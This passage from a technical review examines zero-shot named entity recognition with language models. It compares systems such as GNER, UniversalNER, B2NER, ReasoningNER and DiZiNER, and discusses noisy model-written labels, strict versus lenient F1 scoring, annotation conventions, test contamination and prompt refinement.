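Most of the improvement came from choosing the right entity type more often. Ding and colleagues suggest that including "flew to" before "New York" leads the model to use the context instead of just memorizing that New York is a place. When they put ambiguous names such as Jordan, Amazon and Mercury after "flew to", the model labelled them correctly. The tags mainly reduced boundary errors. A more detailed scheme, with separate tags for one-word mentions and the ends of longer ones, scored slightly lower, at 61.2.

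The researchers also argue that judging every word helps the model find more entities, but the share of missed entities barely changed. None of the three measures covers non-entities tagged as entities, such as "reporters" tagged as PERSON, so the study does not directly show whether non-entity text prevents these errors.

The full-sized GNER averaged 66.1 on the seven usual test sets, 12.7 points more than UniversalNER, which used the same 7-billion-parameter base model and Pile-NER passages. In the small study, non-entity text and tags added only 2.8 points, so other differences between the two systems probably contributed. GNER also lost much of its accuracy when Zamai and colleagues retrained it with little label overlap.

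Another difference is that GNER can recover from an early mistake if it keeps several candidate outputs while writing, a technique called beam search. In "What was the fog rated?", the words "the fog" look ordinary until the model reaches "rated", which suggests a film title. A candidate that tagged "the fog" as a title can then rank above one that did not. With four candidates, GNER's average rose by 1 point. UniversalNER's average fell by 0.6 points with two candidates, perhaps because its answers contain no surrounding words that could reveal a mistake.

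### The cost of copying the sentence

Rewriting the whole text makes the output much longer and gives the model more chances to copy it wrongly. GNER sometimes leaves words out, repeats them or replaces them. It corrected "manattan" to "manhattan", shortened "norz norz norz" to "norz norz", and wrote "bront" for "brontë" because the T5 version's vocabulary lacks the full word. Substitutions made up 58% of the copying problems in the LLaMA version and 75% in the T5 version.

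These copying errors matter because a program has to match each tag to a word in the original. Ding and colleagues do this by finding the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts, then transferring the tags. Without this step, the average fell by 1.2 points for the 780-million-parameter T5 model and by 0.3 for LLaMA, so the errors reduced accuracy only slightly.

GNER's format also allows only one tag per word, so it cannot mark one entity inside another, such as a place name within the name of a university. Matching cannot fix this. Ding and colleagues therefore left two datasets with such nested entities out of their training.

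### One question or many

GNER is slower than a model that lists only the entities because its output is longer, but it is still faster than UniversalNER, which needs a separate query for each entity type. Yang and colleagues compared speeds on similar hardware.

| Model | Questions per text | Output | Texts per second | Average F1 on the seven sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniversalNER-7B | One per type | Entities only | 1.6 | 53.4 |
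| GNER-7B | One | Whole text with tags | 4.0 | 66.1 |
| B2NER-7B | One | Entities only | 16.1 | 69.8 |

Zhou and colleagues used separate questions, although this was slower, because a single query had scored 3.3 points lower. They point out that separate questions also break a complex task into simple ones, besides avoiding divided attention.

The scores of GNER and B2NER show that a model can be accurate with a single query for all entity types. The explanation could still be right, because B2NER also has a newer base model and better training data, and both systems might score even higher with separate questions. The best format may also depend on how much the requested types overlap, because only a query that lists both PERSON and SCIENTIST shows the model that it has to choose between them.

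### Labels from people and from models

On the seven held-out sets, UniversalNER did better with human-annotated datasets alone (57.2) than with Pile-NER alone (53.4), and best with both (61.8). (The text of the paper gives the last figure as 60.0, but the seven scores in its results table average 61.8. Yang and colleagues list slightly different scores for UniversalNER that do average 60.0, so the two figures probably come from different versions of the results.)

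Adding Pile-NER to the human annotations still helped, mainly on the film and restaurant queries in the two MIT sets. It raised the average on those sets by 13 points, but by only 1 point on the five CrossNER sets. The human-annotated datasets probably contained little that resembled the MIT queries, and Pile-NER's wider range of types and texts helped fill that gap.

B2NER, whose human-annotated data was already varied, lost only 0.2 points on average without Pile-NER. *GLiNER* reports a similar pattern for models tested on the datasets they were trained on. Training first on Pile-NER added 5.6 points when each dataset supplied 100 human-annotated examples, but only 0.8 when each supplied up to 10,000.

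These comparisons vary the texts and entity types as well as the source of the labels. In *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels*, Merdjanovska, Golde and Akbik (2026) isolated the effect of the labels. They had large language models annotate the training splits of four datasets, then compared small encoders trained on those labels with encoders trained on the clean labels for the same texts.

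| Dataset | F1 of the labelling model | F1 after training on its labels | F1 after training on clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| OntoNotes | 66.2 | 65.5 | 82.0 |
| 2003 news data (part) | 83.5 | 84.4 | 94.8 |
| BC5CDR (diseases and chemicals) | 74.2 | 71.2 | 85.4 |
| Wikigold (Wikipedia) | 73.4 | 70.3 | 79.7 |

The small models scored within about 3 points of the model that wrote their labels, and 9 to 17 points below those trained on clean labels. Merdjanovska and colleagues conclude that label quality limits how well the small models can perform in practice.

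UniversalNER seems to contradict this, because it averaged 53.4 on the seven sets, while GPT-3.5, which wrote its training labels, averaged 47.5. Nearly all of that lead comes from the film queries, where GPT-3.5 scored only 5.3. Without them, UniversalNER averages 55.3 and GPT-3.5 averages 54.5. However, UniversalNER led by about 7 points on a larger collection of datasets, so a student model can outperform its teacher. GPT-3.5 chose its own types when it wrote the labels, which may be easier than finding the types a test requires, so GPT-3.5's test score may understate the quality of its labels.

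Human labels contain mistakes too. *CleanCoNLL* (2023) describes a revision of the 2003 news data that changed 7% of the labels.

### Mistakes that pass from one model to the next

Even after Zhou and colleagues removed the obvious catch-all labels from Pile-NER, "concept" was one of the ten most common types, and "feature", "unit" and "characteristic" were also frequent. The rarer names include the abbreviation "FAC", for facility, and the plural "animals". A model trained on these labels has to learn several names for the same type and some names that could apply to almost anything.

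Studies disagree on whether language models mark too much or too little. *Universal NER v2* (2026), a multilingual benchmark separate from UniversalNER, gave several models the human annotators' guidelines. On one group of parallel datasets, GPT and Gemini marked 30 to 90% more entities than the annotators did. In one English set, GPT marked 1,262 entities and the annotators marked 682. Many of the extra ones seemed to be generic references to organizations. *NoiseBench* (2024) also found that language models marked too many entities, while crowd workers' errors were mostly missed entities.

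By contrast, *FiNERweb* (2025) reports that invented entities are rare in its model-annotated data and that missed entities are the main weakness. But this finding is based on another language model's assessment of 25 examples per language. If both models use a similarly broad definition of an entity, the second will accept labels that a human annotator would reject.

The experiments by Merdjanovska and colleagues suggest that the answer also depends on the data and the prompt. The table sorts the errors of one labelling model, gpt-oss-120b, into four kinds.

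| Dataset | Prompt | Missed | Invented | Wrong type | Wrong boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 news data | Basic | 17% | 43% | 32% | 8% |
| 2003 news data | Schema | 27% | 16% | 29% | 28% |
| Wikigold | Schema | 27% | 32% | 25% | 17% |
| BC5CDR | Schema | 63% | 19% | 0% | 18% |

A missed mention does more harm than missing data because it can teach the model to ignore an entity it should have found. In GNER's format, each word of the missed mention gets the tag O. Absent-type queries can have the same effect. If GPT-3.5 labelled a place only as COUNTY, LOCATION does not appear among that passage's types, and the sampling method may pick it as an absent type. The model is then trained to return an empty list for LOCATION, although the passage contains a location. Drawing types by frequency makes this error more likely for broad, common types. It still gave the best results, so the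 benefit of practice with empty answers must have outweighed the harm from the false ones.

Merdjanovska and colleagues tested how much of the damage comes from learning wrong labels. They used the clean labels to identify every mislabeled word in the news data and excluded those words from training. The model then scored almost as well as one trained on clean labels, so most of the damage had come from learning the wrong labels, and losing some examples mattered little.

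Label errors are much harder to find without clean labels. The researchers' practical method ignores a word during training if the model's prediction disagrees with the label and the model's confidence is below a threshold. It works best when it targets one kind of error, such as missed mentions. The best version for each dataset raised average F1 by 0.8 to 2.0 points, which closes a small part of the gap with training on clean labels. Choosing that version requires some clean labels to measure which errors are most common.

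### Giving an entity several types

Even an accurate label can mislead a model if it is the only one an entity receives. Stanford is a university, an educational institution and an organization, but most training data gives it only one of these types. A model trained on that data may not learn to return Stanford when asked for either of the others.

Cai, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Missing Entities in Zero-Shot Named Entity Recognition*, tried to correct this. They started with Llama-3-8B, already trained on IEPile, a large collection of mostly existing datasets, and had a language model list synonyms and broader terms for each entity type. They then changed the training examples in three ways:

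1. They replaced each type in the prompt with a random name from its list.
2. They shuffled the order of the types.
3. They inserted further synonyms and broader terms at random, and added the entity to the answer under every name that applied.

An example that originally asked only for UNIVERSITY might now ask for EDUCATIONAL INSTITUTION and INSTITUTION, with "Stanford" as the answer to both. The first model made many mistakes on these altered prompts, so the researchers trained a second model to correct them, giving it the text, the types and the first model's answer. In the tests, they merged both models' answers.

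An entity can now have several types, but CrossNER accepts only one. A final step therefore searches a text database for information about each entity and has Llama-3-8B choose the best type. The table shows averages over the five CrossNER subjects.

| System | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model, ordinary data | 49.1 | 54.0 | 50.8 |
| Both models | 69.4 | 49.5 | 57.4 |
| First model, with type correction | 53.6 | 72.8 | 61.3 |
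| Both models, with type correction | 63.4 | 68.5 | 65.7 |

Adding the second model raised recall by 20 points and lowered precision by less than 5. The first model could evidently recognize many more entities than it returned. This fits the idea that single-type labels make a model interpret a given name too narrowly.

The experiment doesn't prove that the extra types caused the gain. The second model also had more training, learned from the first model's mistakes and was given its answers. Merging two sets of answers tends to raise recall in any case. A fairer control would be a second model trained in the same way to correct mistakes on the original, single-type data.

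Type correction alone raised F1 by 10.5 points, compared with 6.6 for the second model alone. Part of the gain from correction may come from the database, which Cai and colleagues built from sources similar to CrossNER's. Adding the second model to type correction raised F1 by another 4.4 points. The second model also returned more entities that were not in the answer key, especially for common types such as PERSON and for the catch-all "miscellaneous" class. It returned fewer such entities for domain-specific types, so teaching a model that an entity can have several types did not make it over-predict every type.

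## What the scoring counts as an error

Under strict F1, an answer is an error whenever it differs from the answer key, even if most readers would accept it. A low score on an unfamiliar dataset can therefore mean that the model applied a type incorrectly, or that it applied the type correctly but did not match the annotators' conventions. A user who wants a list of cuisines can't use a model that confuses cuisines with opening hours, but would hardly mind if it returned "asian cuisine" instead of "asian".

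### Half credit for partly correct spans

When UniversalNER looks for CUISINE in the restaurant query "any asian cuisine around", it returns "asian cuisine", but the answer key has only "asian". Strict F1 counts this as one wrong prediction and one missed entity, so the query scores 0. Zhou and colleagues argue that such an answer can still be viewed as correct. They rescored their models with half credit for any prediction that shares a word with the right answer, which makes precision, recall and F1 for this query all 0.5.

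| Model | Restaurant, strict | Restaurant, half credit | Average of seven sets, strict | Average, half credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 32.8 | 40.1 | 47.5 | 50.9 |
| UniversalNER-7B, Pile-NER only | 31.7 | 40.3 | 53.4 | 56.7 |
| UniversalNER-7B, with human annotations added | 35.2 | 39.4 | 61.8 | 64.8 |

The averages rose by only about 3 points. Full credit would double each gain, because F1 is twice the number of correct answers divided by the total of predicted and annotated entities, and only the number of correct answers changes. The Pile-NER version would then average about 60 and score about 49 on the restaurant queries. Boundary errors therefore account for at most about a third of the 51 points that UniversalNER gained on those queries from further training.

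The Pile-NER version's result on the music set looks wrong. Its score falls from 65.0 to 62.9 with half credit, but giving the same answers extra credit can't lower the score. Without that set, the average gain is 4.2 points instead of 3.3.

Boundary errors also accounted for little of the gap in the Japanese clinical test. More lenient scoring raised the best zero-shot score by 12 points, and fine-tuning added another 57.

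When a model already chooses types well, boundary errors can lower its score more than type errors do. Merdjanovska and colleagues sorted the errors in their best set of model-written labels for OntoNotes, which had an F1 of 70.8. Partly overlapping spans made up 30.2% of the errors and wrong types only 9.3%, while the rest were missed or invented entities. Full credit for the overlapping spans would raise F1 to roughly 83, assuming they had the right type.

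*Trusted Knowledge Extraction for Operations and Maintenance Intelligence* describes four versions of F1 that help separate these kinds of error.

| Version | Must the type match? | Must the span match exactly? |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | Yes | Yes |
| Exact | No | Yes |
| Type | Yes | No, an overlap is enough |
| Partial | No | No, an overlap is enough |

If a model scores much higher on Type than on Strict, its errors are mainly in where entities start and end. If it scores much higher on Exact than on Strict, it finds the right words but gives them the wrong types. The 2025 paper uses all four measures, whereas most papers on zero-shot NER report only Strict. *Chinese Labor Law Large Language Model Benchmark* (2026) scores more finely, giving credit according to how many characters the predicted and correct spans share.

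None of these overlap measures can give credit for a reasonable answer where the answer key has no entity. Half credit also gives no points for labelling a scientist as PERSON when the dataset's label is SCIENTIST, although PERSON is true. It can also be too generous, since "York" gets the same credit for "New York" as "asian cuisine" gets for "asian".

### When the dataset is at fault

In some cases, a model loses points for following the instructions. MultiNERD's guidelines define TIME as well-defined intervals, including years. GoLLIE therefore labelled years as TIME, but Sainz and colleagues found that the dataset's annotators had not. GoLLIE's F1 on TIME was 3.5. Understanding the guidelines better could not have fixed this, because the labels contradict them.

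Other types have no clear limits. PLOT, in the film queries, covers events such as a murder, characters such as vampires, and a film's country of origin. GoLLIE scored 5.1 on it. CrossNER's catch-all "miscellaneous" class is just as vague, and GoLLIE scored 5.2 on that class in the AI set and 30.8 in the literature set. Sainz and colleagues argue that such types are a problem for people as well as machines.

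An annotation convention can be clear but unusual. According to *CoNLL#* (2024), many mentions in a Spanish dataset from 2002 include the surrounding quotation marks. Under strict F1, a model that leaves the marks out gets no credit for finding the entity.

Reasonable answers and the answer key can differ widely. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) reviewed annotations of propaganda and of errors in machine-written text. The model annotations that reviewers judged correct had only a 24% character overlap with the human ones, or 51% on a softer measure. Reviewers judged 45.3% of 108 human annotations correct, about the same share as for the models. These tasks leave more room for opinion than finding names does, so the figures for NER are probably less extreme.

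### A possible ceiling on held-out scores

Yang and colleagues examined the errors of B2NER's 20-billion-parameter version, which averaged 72.1 on the seven usual test sets. They concluded that each dataset's own annotation standards were a key problem. In "any restaurants open right now", for example, the answer key marks "open right now" as OPERATING HOURS, but a reader could just as well mark only "right now". In a query about hamburger restaurants, the key marks "hamburger" as a dish, though it could also describe a cuisine.

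Yang and colleagues describe such conventions as hidden, widespread and hard to describe in writing. They worry that models may soon reach the highest scores possible on these datasets without training on them. The scores would then no longer reflect further progress in understanding entity types, so they call for a dedicated benchmark or a new evaluation method.

However, the conventions are regular enough for a model to learn, since training B2NER-7B on the restaurant queries raised its score on them by 27 points. Any ceiling on the score therefore depends on how much information about the conventions the prompt contains.

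Later results suggest that the ceiling was further away than it seemed, at least for restaurants. B2NER's larger version scored 57.1 on the restaurant data, while Kim and Yoon report 67.3 for their own method and 69.3 for EvoPrompt, a 2025 prompting method. Neither method trains a model on the restaurant labels. On the five CrossNER sets, Kim and Yoon's method averaged 75.7, barely above the larger B2NER's 75.3, which is more consistent with a nearby ceiling. But the 2026 system that puts the text in the prompt twice did well on the usual sets using definitions that spell out some local habits, such as counting "nearby" as a LOCATION. At least some of these conventions can therefore be written down.

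### Putting the conventions in the prompt

If unwritten habits cause much of the gap, telling a model about them should raise its score without further training. Kim, Kim and Aizawa (2026) tested this in *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation*, using 100 abstracts from each of three biomedical datasets. They first gave general-purpose models a short instruction and the list of types, then added the guidelines written for the human annotators. The table shows strict F1 for the reasoning versions of the models.

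| Dataset | GPT-5, short prompt | GPT-5, with guidelines | Gemini 2.5 Pro, short prompt | Gemini 2.5 Pro, with guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCBI Disease | 46 | 73 | 40 | 63 |
| BC5CDR | 80 | 85 | 68 | 76 |
| BioRED | 74 | 76 | 61 | 67 |

Kim and colleagues attribute the low scores with the short prompt to a mismatch in conventions rather than a lack of knowledge. The NCBI dataset, for example, divides diseases into four types, including one for combined mentions such as "breast and ovarian cancer" and one for disease names that describe another noun, such as a gene. Medical knowledge alone may not be enough to infer these rules.

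GPT-5's gain of 27 points comes partly from learning the annotators' habits, but the guidelines also explain what the four types mean, which the short prompt did not. On BC5CDR, where the types are simply chemicals and diseases, the guidelines added only 5 points.

Labelled examples are another way to convey the conventions. *IntLawNER* (2026) tests recent models on texts about international law, with and without five examples in the prompt. The examples raised F1 by 0.5 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and by 14.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which moved from near the bottom of the ranking to second place. The paper's explanation is that the examples correct the model's sense of the labelling boundaries rather than supply a missing ability. This is plausible, since five examples can't teach a model much law.

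More examples in the prompt can help further. *Scaling Performance and Low-Resource Annotation with Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that going from 10 to 500 examples raised Llama-3.1-8B's F1 by 6 to 17 points on four datasets, though F1 on the hardest one still reached only 34.8.

In the multilingual benchmark *Universal NER v2*, the models received the annotators' guidelines, but the best model agreed with the human annotators at an average F1 of only 49.7, while the annotators agreed with each other at 74.1. Either annotation conventions don't explain all of the errors, or the models can't yet apply all of the conventions from a prompt. The benchmark's creators expect better prompts to narrow the gap. A score of 100 is not a realistic target, because people who follow the same rules still disagree.

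### Checking the errors directly

Automatic scores can't separate misunderstanding an entity type from not knowing a dataset's labeling conventions, but people can review the errors. For *Distilling Large Language Models for Efficient Clinical Information Extraction* (2025), two medical students compared the model's labels with the answer key for 170 randomly chosen errors per task. They judged whether the model was wrong, partly right, or right where the key was wrong. The same check on CrossNER and MIT would give a much better estimate of how many "errors" are defensible, but it would need a fourth category for cases where both answers are reasonable.

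Without such a review, error counts are hard to interpret. *A Cooperative Multi-Agent Framework for Zero-Shot Named Entity Recognition* (2025) reports that 72.3% of its system's errors on one dataset were missed entities or spans that overlapped the correct one. The paper suggests that incomplete annotations or the model's prior knowledge may be the cause, but the counts alone can't show which.

A language model can do the reviewing at lower cost. *En-ViMedNER* (2026) uses one to match predicted entities with the answer key when the text and the answers are in different languages, where exact matching would reject valid translations. But the results depend on which model is the judge. In *Do LLMs Judge Distantly Supervised Named Entity Labels Well?* (2026), models judged the quality of labelled sentences in Luxembourgish. GPT-5 judged sentences without entities almost perfectly, while Gemma-3-27B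 rejected all 60 of them, apparently because it treated the absence of entities as an annotation mistake.

### Test data seen in pretraining

Contamination can have the opposite effect from unwritten conventions and make a model look better than it is. If the test sentences and their labels were in the pretraining data, the model may partly recall the answers. *NLP Evaluation in trouble* (2023) shows that ChatGPT, GitHub Copilot and WizardCoder could reproduce the first lines of the 2003 news dataset, including the tags. Copies of the dataset are on GitHub, a code-sharing site that supplied training data for all three.

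Those lines come from the training set, so they don't prove that the models had memorized the test set. *CoNLL#*, which provides a corrected test set, says that models probably saw the data during pretraining and that this may explain their high scores.

Contamination could affect GoLLIE too, because its base model was trained on large amounts of code. Sainz and colleagues could not check this because they had no access to that model's pretraining data. They point out that their baseline uses the same base model, so contamination should not affect its comparison with GoLLIE. Contamination could still raise both scores and make the gap between familiar and unfamiliar datasets look smaller. It probably helped little on FabNER, where GoLLIE's score was very low.

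### A scoring bug that widened the gap

Mistakes in the scoring program can also distort the gap. InstructUIE's original script counted the placeholder NONE as an entity, so a model that correctly found no entities in a passage presumably got credit for finding one.

Suppose a model makes 100 predictions for 100 annotated entities and gets 60 right, for an F1 of 60. If it also correctly returns nothing for 50 passages with no annotated entities, and each counts as a correct answer, it has 110 correct answers out of 150. F1 then rises to 73.3, even though the model found no more entities.

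The bug's effect depends on how many passages are empty. When Zhou and colleagues corrected it, InstructUIE's average on the 20 familiar datasets fell by 4 points. On the five CrossNER sets, the corrected average was 50.2, compared with 49.4 in the original paper. Most CrossNER sentences contain several entities, so few are likely to be empty. The bug had therefore inflated scores only on the familiar datasets, which made the gap between InstructUIE's two averages look about 4 or 5 points wider than it was.

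## Reasoning before answering, and rewriting the instructions

Fairer scoring would shrink the measured gap without making any model better at working out what an unfamiliar type means. Four methods from 2025 and 2026 try to improve that ability. One has the model reason in writing, one rewrites its instructions, one sorts entities into broad types first, and one questions the model about its first answer. All four add computation, and some of their gains come from something other than the method's main idea.

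### Training on written reasoning

Most instruction-tuned NER models go straight from the passage to the list of entities. Huang and colleagues argue that this teaches models to match familiar patterns, which then fail on new types. They trained ReasoningNER to explain its choices before answering, in five steps:

1. DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, labelled the Pile-NER passages again and wrote out its reasoning.
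2. The researchers kept an example only if the reasoning justified every entity and the answer followed the schema.
3. Another model, Qwen3-32B, graded the reasoning from 0 to 10, and they kept examples that scored at least 9.
4. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on the resulting 45,787 examples.
5. They trained it further by reinforcement learning on 4,703 examples from human-annotated datasets.

Pile-NER has 45,889 passages, so either the two checks removed almost nothing or the researchers replaced the examples that failed.

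In the last step, the model writes 16 answers to each prompt, and a program gives each answer a reward:

Reward = 10 × F1 + 1 × schema score

F1 runs from 0 to 1 here. The schema score is 1 if the output has the right format and uses only the requested types, and 0 otherwise. Training makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and the rest less likely.

Suppose the model writes three answers for the sentence about Ekeus. A fully correct answer gets 11. An answer that misses "U.N." has an F1 of 0.8 and gets 9. A third answer finds all three entities but adds "official" under JOB, which the prompt did not request. Its F1 is 0.86, but its schema score is 0, so it gets 8.6. The average is 9.5, so training favours the correct answer and discourages the other two, especially the one with the invented type.

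ReasoningNER-8B averaged 72.4 on the usual seven test sets, compared with 65.4 for Qwen3-8B with a plain prompt. But Qwen3-8B also reasons before it answers, so the 7-point difference does not measure how much reasoning helps. A smaller version of the experiment, with Qwen3-1.7B, tests the steps separately.

| Training of the 1.7B model | Average F1 | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.9 | – |
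| Pile-NER with its original labels | 40.3 | +8.4 |
| New labels, without reasoning | 60.6 | +20.3 |
| New labels, with reasoning | 63.0 | +2.4 |
| New labels, with reasoning, then reinforcement learning | 65.1 | +2.1 |

The new labels helped far more than the reasoning did. The larger UniversalNER reached 53.4 with the original labels, so 40.3 could be a weak baseline and the 20-point gain may be somewhat inflated. Huang and colleagues also trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on their data, with reasoning but without reinforcement learning. It scored 63.5, about 10 points above UniversalNER, which has a similar base model. Qwen3-8B scored 70.2 after the same training, so the newer base model added almost 7 points.

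On the 20 datasets compared earlier, ReasoningNER leads UniversalNER by 0.4 points when both were trained on them and by 11.1 when neither was. The benefit is therefore much larger on unfamiliar datasets, but this doesn't show that it is larger for unseen types. The researchers do not score seen and unseen types separately, and ReasoningNER's training examples use the schemas of Pile-NER, which contains nearly all the types in the usual tests.

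The gains on unfamiliar datasets were also uneven. F1 rose from UniversalNER's 22.2 to 57.4 on the vehicle descriptions in FindVehicle, but only from 24.8 to 26.0 on FabNER, and it fell from 36.9 to 33.8 on ACE 2005. One of the paper's examples suggests why. Given ACE's seven types and a sentence that begins "Attorney General John Ashcroft", the model reasons at length about whether the title belongs to an entity, concludes that a title fits none of the types, and returns only "John Ashcroft". The reasoning is sensible, but ACE's annotators also mark titles as mentions of a person, and a model can't deduce that rule from the word "person" by reasoning longer.

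ReasoningNER also did well in other languages, although its NER training was entirely in English. It scored 59.7 in English and 58.4 in German on the multilingual dataset where B2NER-7B had scored 54.8 and 36.6. ReasoningNER's newer base model probably accounts for part of the difference.

The main drawback is long output. For the sentence about Ashcroft, the model wrote several hundred words to extract one name. Huang and colleagues describe this as a limitation, particularly for long documents and large collections.

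### When reasoning is worth its cost

*When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation?* (Haffoudhi, Suchanek and Holzenberger, 2026) tests more directly whether reasoning helps most on unfamiliar material. In entity disambiguation, a related task, the mention is already marked and the system has to decide which database entry it refers to. In a sentence about Mercury's orbit, for example, the right entry is the planet, not the chemical element or the singer. Haffoudhi et al. trained models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on Wikipedia, then tested them on similar material and on fan-written encyclopedias about subjects such as Lego and Star Trek. The table gives the accuracy of the largest models.

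| Method | Familiar material | New subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Scores each candidate separately (reranker) | 81.0 | 77.6 |
| Picks from a list of ten candidates | 79.5 | 77.3 |
| Reasons first, trained by reinforcement learning | 80.5 | 78.0 |
| Reasons first, trained on a larger model's reasoning | 80.4 | 83.7 |

Reasoning before answering did not improve accuracy on familiar material, but raised it by about 6 points on new subjects. On familiar material, the best reasoning model corrected the reranker in 2.9% of cases and went wrong where the reranker was right in 3.0%. On new subjects, these figures were 9.2% and 3.2%. The gain was largest, at 8.7 points, for names shared by several entries whose titles differ only by an added note, such as "Batman" and "Batman (Lego)".

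The type of training mattered as much as the reasoning itself. With reinforcement learning alone, the model did about as well as the reranker on new subjects. The different base models don't explain the gap between the last two rows, because the model in the last row scored only 77.9 when it learned from its own attempts, graded by the larger model. A 4-billion-parameter model that reasoned first but had no training for the task scored 67.8, well below the reranker.

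These results fit the pattern in ReasoningNER's scores, but the gain may not fully carry over to entity recognition. Haffoudhi and colleagues give the model the mention and a short description of each candidate, so it doesn't have to decide where a span ends or whether a word counts as an entity. Reasoning can hurt performance on tasks where finding the right stretch of text matters most. *ContractEval* (2025), which tests models on finding risky clauses in contracts, reports that switching on reasoning lowered F1 for most models, including Qwen3 with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, and suggests that reasoning leads models to include irrelevant clauses.

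Reasoning can't supply missing facts either. *Think Before You Link* (2026) found no significant gain from reasoning alone when models linked rare entities in several languages. Reasoning did help when the models could also search for information.

### Rewriting the instructions where models disagree

Kim and Yoon's DiZiNER leaves the models unchanged and improves the prompt. It imitates the pilot phase of an annotation project, in which several people label the same texts, compare their answers and clarify the rules. Kim and Yoon use eight open models from different developers, with 8 to 24 billion parameters, as annotators, and GPT-5 mini as the supervisor. Each round has three steps:

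1. All eight models label the same 25 texts.
2. A program finds the words on which they disagree most.
3. The supervisor looks for patterns in these disagreements and rewrites the instructions, adding some rules for all the models and some for individual ones.

The names and definitions of the types stay the same throughout, as do the positive and negative examples that come with them.

One measure of disagreement about a word starts from p, the share of models that chose each tag. Models that usually agree with the others get more weight.

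Label conflict = 1 − (sum of p² over all tags)

Suppose all eight models have equal weight. Five tag "official" in "U.N. official Ekeus" as outside any entity, and three tag it as the second word of an organization. Label conflict is 1 − (0.625² + 0.375²), or 0.47. Conflict over entity type is 0, because the three models that marked the word chose the same type. Conflict over boundaries is 4 × 0.375 × 0.625, or 0.94. The final score is the highest of the three, 0.94. The program sends the 20% of words with the highest scores to the supervisor, which might then add a rule that job titles are not part of an organization's name.

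After up to five rounds, the method chooses a model and a version of the instructions without any correct labels. It ranks the combinations by how well each model agrees with the others, and the reported score is the average of the top three. Agreement predicts F1 well on some datasets, with a correlation of 0.92 on CrossNER's politics set.

DiZiNER averaged 69.6 on 18 benchmarks, 8.0 points above the best earlier zero-shot results, and beat those results on 14 of the 18. On the 13 benchmarks with results from trained systems, it cut the gap to the best of them from 32.0 points to 20.9. The count of 14 excludes GPT-5 mini with a plain prompt, which averaged 64.2 but beat DiZiNER on four benchmarks and tied with it on FabNER. Including it would lower the count to 10.

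### Did the instructions cause the gain?

Kim and Yoon infer that the improvement came from better instructions rather than the models' capacity, because the small annotators outperformed their supervisor. Their other experiments support a weaker conclusion.

Combining the eight models helped a great deal, even before any rewriting. A majority vote on their first answers averaged 66.6, 2.4 points above GPT-5 mini. DiZiNER averaged 3 points more than the vote, but the vote did better on 6 of the 18 benchmarks. On the 2003 news data, the vote reached 93.2, about the same as UniversalNER after training on that dataset.

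The supervisor's ability mattered too. With three other supervisors of 70 to 120 billion parameters, the score fell from 71.1 to between 65.1 and 66.0 on CrossNER's AI set, and from 72.7 to between 69.0 and 71.0 on its literature set. A majority vote without a supervisor scored 73.0 on the AI set, well above the scores with these three supervisors.

The starting instructions also had some effect. With five different versions, the AI score averaged 67.2 and never reached 71.1.

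The researchers report that the eight models improved on their own first answers by 14.9 points on average across 13 benchmarks and by 4.8 on CrossNER. This is the closest they come to comparing their method with plain prompting on the same models. However, they measured these gains on the small sets of texts used to rewrite the instructions, and picked each model's best round after seeing the scores, which exaggerates the benefit. A better test would be to give the final instructions to GPT-5 mini, whose score should also rise if the instructions explain the gain.

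In the most successful versions of DiZiNER's instructions, 53% of the rules concerned where a span ends or what counts as an entity, and only 21% concerned the choice between types. Less successful versions had more rules about types. The span rules DiZiNER learned included leaving the @ sign out of usernames and the word "district" out of "Fucheng district". DiZiNER therefore seems to help mainly by working out annotation conventions, and less by changing how models understand the types.

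It can do this only where the models disagree. If all eight leave out pronouns, the program finds no conflict, even if the dataset's annotators marked them. Kim and Yoon tested this indirectly by replacing the models' consensus with human labels. The average rose by only 0.3 points, but the score rose by 10.5 on ACE 2005 and 5.6 on OntoNotes, partly because the labels showed how to treat pronouns. Even the human labels didn't help on FabNER, although trained models score around 80 there.

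DiZiNER is zero-shot in that it needs no labels, but it needs text from the target dataset. Kim and Yoon took 25 unlabelled texts per round from each benchmark's training split. Most users who want to label a collection will have that much text. The supervisor also uses a written statement of the task's goal, and without it the average over six datasets fell from 77.6 to 71.9. Whoever writes that statement needs some idea of what the annotations are for.

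Kim and colleagues use a similar loop, with a small amount of supervision, to refine existing annotation guidelines for biomedical datasets. They report good potential but substantial room for improvement.

### Broad types first

SAM-NER separates finding entities from choosing their types. Cai and colleagues built it on Llama-3-8B, and it works in three stages:

1. Two fine-tuned models look for entities. One learned from IEPile, the collection of mostly human-annotated datasets, and the other from Pile-NER.
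2. A classifier assigns each entity one of 14 broad types, such as PERSON, MEDICINE or CREATIVE WORK.
3. An unmodified language model reads the definitions of the broad and target types and picks the final one.

In CrossNER's science set, the model would first label "Marie Curie" as PERSON and then as SCIENTIST. This second step is meant to prevent the error GoLLIE made with scientists, since PERSON is now only an intermediate answer.

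SAM-NER averaged 66.3 on the five CrossNER sets, and 64.3 when Qwen2.5-7B replaced Llama in most of the stages. The IEPile model alone scored 50.9. Cai and colleagues do not test Llama-3-8B with a plain prompt, so the gain over plain prompting is unknown. Huang and colleagues report that the newer Qwen3-8B averages 66.1 on the same sets with a plain prompt, so a better base model can do about as well as the whole procedure.

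Some of SAM-NER's accuracy comes from a simple rule in the first stage, which discards any single word that only the Pile-NER model found. That model often returns ordinary words such as "data", "system" and "user", which the researchers attribute to noise in its training labels. Without the rule, the average score falls by 4.3 points, and the score on the AI set falls by 7.4. SAM-NER thus partly corrects for imperfect labels, a problem that ReasoningNER addresses by replacing the labels.

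Cai and colleagues derived the 14 broad types from existing datasets and warn that they may be too coarse for specialized subjects. The last stage also depends on clear definitions, and can become unstable when the definitions of two target types overlap.

### Questions about the first answer

In *DE-NER*, Zhang and Liu (2026) have language models discuss an answer before settling on it. One model makes a first attempt. A second, the questioner, asks about something doubtful, such as a missing entity or an uncertain type, and a third replies. After two to four questions, the first model reads the discussion and gives its final answer. In one example, the first attempt missed Sp1. The questioner asked about Sp1's biological role, the third model replied that it regulates genes, and the first model then correctly labelled it a protein.

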